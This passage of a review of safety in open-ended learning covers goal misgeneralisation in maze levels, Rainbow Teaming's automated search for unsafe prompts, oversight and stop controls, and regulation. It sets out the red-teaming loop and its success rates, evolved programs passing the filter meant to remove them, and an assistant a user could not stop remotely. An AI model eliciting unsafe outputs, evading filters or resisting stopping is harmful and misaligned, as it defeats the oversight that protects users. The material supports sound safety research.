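Making levels harder did not work as a substitute for maximizing regret. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues rewarded the teacher for lowering the student's return, about 80 percent of the stored levels in Cheese in the Corner were unsolvable for most training mixtures, and the students did badly even on ordinary levels.

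These results are good evidence that the choice of levels affects which goal an agent learns, but the games are small, and the researchers designed them to bring out the problem. In Cheese on a Dish, for instance, the agent's input repeats the dish's position six times. Results may also differ in longer training programmes. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages shapes an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments. The paper tests agents from each of more than 100 training pipelines in over 250 new environments.

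### Searching for a model's failures

Open-ended search can also look for faults in a finished model. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, adapted MAP-Elites to find prompts that make a language model respond unsafely. Their grid has ten categories of risk and ten styles of attack, so it holds 100 prompts. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a stored prompt and a different cell of the grid, favouring cells whose prompts work poorly.
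2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell.
3. The model under test responds to the new prompt.
4. A judge model compares this response with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The system keeps whichever prompt led to the less safe response.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92 percent of the stored prompts worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98 percent worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Against Llama 2, the search did worse when it wrote each prompt from scratch or rewrote prompts only within their own cell. This suggests that prompts from one category helped the search find prompts for others. The models are old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models.

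Samvelyan and colleagues then trained Llama 2 to refuse prompts from 12 of these searches. On 300 prompts from three other searches, the success rate fell from 92 to 0.3 percent, while scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one point. But when they ran a new search against the retrained model, the success rate reached 39 percent. This figure is a better guide to the remaining weaknesses, because the new search could adapt to the retrained model.

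The results also depend on which judge scores the prompts. In another test, the researchers generated 1,000 prompts covering 100 harmful behaviours. One classifier counted eight as successful and another counted 66. In a cybersecurity test, the automatic judge counted every prompt as successful, while human experts accepted 80 to 94 percent.

According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, using the method in a new setting requires choosing the features of the grid, a way to alter prompts and a way to compare them. Sheth and colleagues suggest using similar searches to test a whole open-ended process as it runs.

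### Where a designer can intervene

Designers can first steer an open-ended system by choosing its problem space, the set of environments its generator can build. A generator that cannot build a locked room will never trap an agent in one. Such limits can also end discovery early, as the original POET's few obstacle types did, or make an agent less safe. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested ACCEL with different kinds of edit in mazes where the intended goal was to reach the cheese. ACCEL could teach this goal when edits could move walls and place the cheese anywhere, but not when edits could move only walls and the generator always put the cheese in the corner. Sheth and colleagues propose keeping the search close to behaviour known to be safe and limiting how complex each new result may be, but they did not test either measure.

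A filter acts on results the generator has produced. Rainbow Teaming discards a rewritten prompt if it is too similar to its parent, which removed about 24 percent of the rewritten prompts. Without the filter, 99 percent of the final prompts worked instead of 92 percent, but they were much more alike. This filter promotes variety rather than safety, but the same comparison would show what a system loses by using a safety filter. A safety filter should also be checked for evasion, because Avida's programs evolved to pass the test that was supposed to remove them.

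Filtering behaviours after testing them is too late if the test itself can do harm, for example by breaking a robot. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore propose a benchmark in which novelty search must find as many behaviours as possible without testing any that crash into a wall.

People can also choose which results the search builds on. Ecoffet and colleagues cite an experiment where human choices made novelty search more efficient, but say researchers still need to find out whether such choices make the results safer. Human attention is limited, but when vision-language models replaced Picbreeder's users, they produced less varied pictures. Sheth and colleagues suggest using low-compute monitors to check everything and pass doubtful cases to stronger models or people. They also propose updating models of human preferences as the system changes, and developing overseers that evolve with it.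 These overseers would also need repeated checks.

Developers can restrict what agents do outside the simulation without changing the search inside it. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest first testing POET's walkers in a second simulator with different physical constants, as a cheap substitute for testing on real ground. Sheth and colleagues recommend sandboxes and limits on consequential actions while evaluation methods mature. Neither paper measures how much such restrictions reduce discovery. The reduction is probably small if the simulator contains everything the system needs to learn, and large if the system has to learn from real experiments or customers.

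The last resort is to stop the run and return to an earlier state. This works well inside a simulator if the system has saved its agents, levels and settings, although it discards everything found since. Going back can't restore deleted email or withdraw code that other people have copied. The stop control also has to work when an agent has lost its instructions. In one such case, a user could not stop an assistant remotely. Stopping during a plateau can prevent later discoveries, such as box surfing in hide-and-seek.

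### Safety, speed and novelty

Sheth and colleagues argue that designers can't maximize safety, speed and novelty together. They claim, without proving it, that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Speed is the rate at which a system generates new results, novelty is how original those results are, and safety means keeping to constraints and avoiding harm.

Their example is OpenClaw, the AI assistant with the insecure skill collection. It reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of launch. Without a slower-growing collection for comparison, the example doesn't show that the growth caused the vulnerabilities.

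A weaker version of the claim is plausible, in which safety trades off against speed and novelty when review capacity is fixed. If reviewers can check 100 results a day and the system makes 1,000, they have to slow it down or leave 900 unchecked. More original results may also take longer to check. But hiring more reviewers or improving the automatic checks would raise safety without reducing speed or novelty.

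The ACCEL experiments are evidence against the strict version. With the same amount of training, allowing more kinds of edit gave the system a wider range of levels and made its agents more likely to learn the intended goal. The strict version might still hold for a system that already makes the best possible use of its resources, but Sheth and colleagues don't limit it to such systems. Their practical advice doesn't depend on the claim. They want designers to state which of the three they are giving up, and to accept less novelty in drug discovery than in art or games.

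They also reply to three opposing views:

- **Groups of agents may learn to cooperate without outside control.** Sheth and colleagues answer that cooperation in controlled experiments may not last in longer, less constrained runs.
- **Open-ended methods make models more robust.** They agree, and cite Rainbow Teaming, but say that the same methods can produce failures outside the range that anyone has tested.
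- **Constraints will either fail or remove the benefits.** They answer that they want early safety analysis, not broad limits on development.

The third reply covers the drawbacks of constraints but not whether they would work. It is also milder than the paper's stated position that the risks must be addressed "before further development".

### Rules for systems that keep learning

Sheth and colleagues recommend that policymakers require audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems. They also say companies should test their oversight and assess catastrophic risks together with outside experts and governments. They don't specify what counts as sufficiently capable or how often to repeat an audit.

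The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment. For example, a provider could plan monthly updates to a credit-scoring model. An open-ended system's future changes are much harder to specify, although a provider might be able to specify limits on them. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. Neither article mentions open-endedness. The Act also doesn't cover research on a system before its release, so most of the experiments described here would fall outside it.
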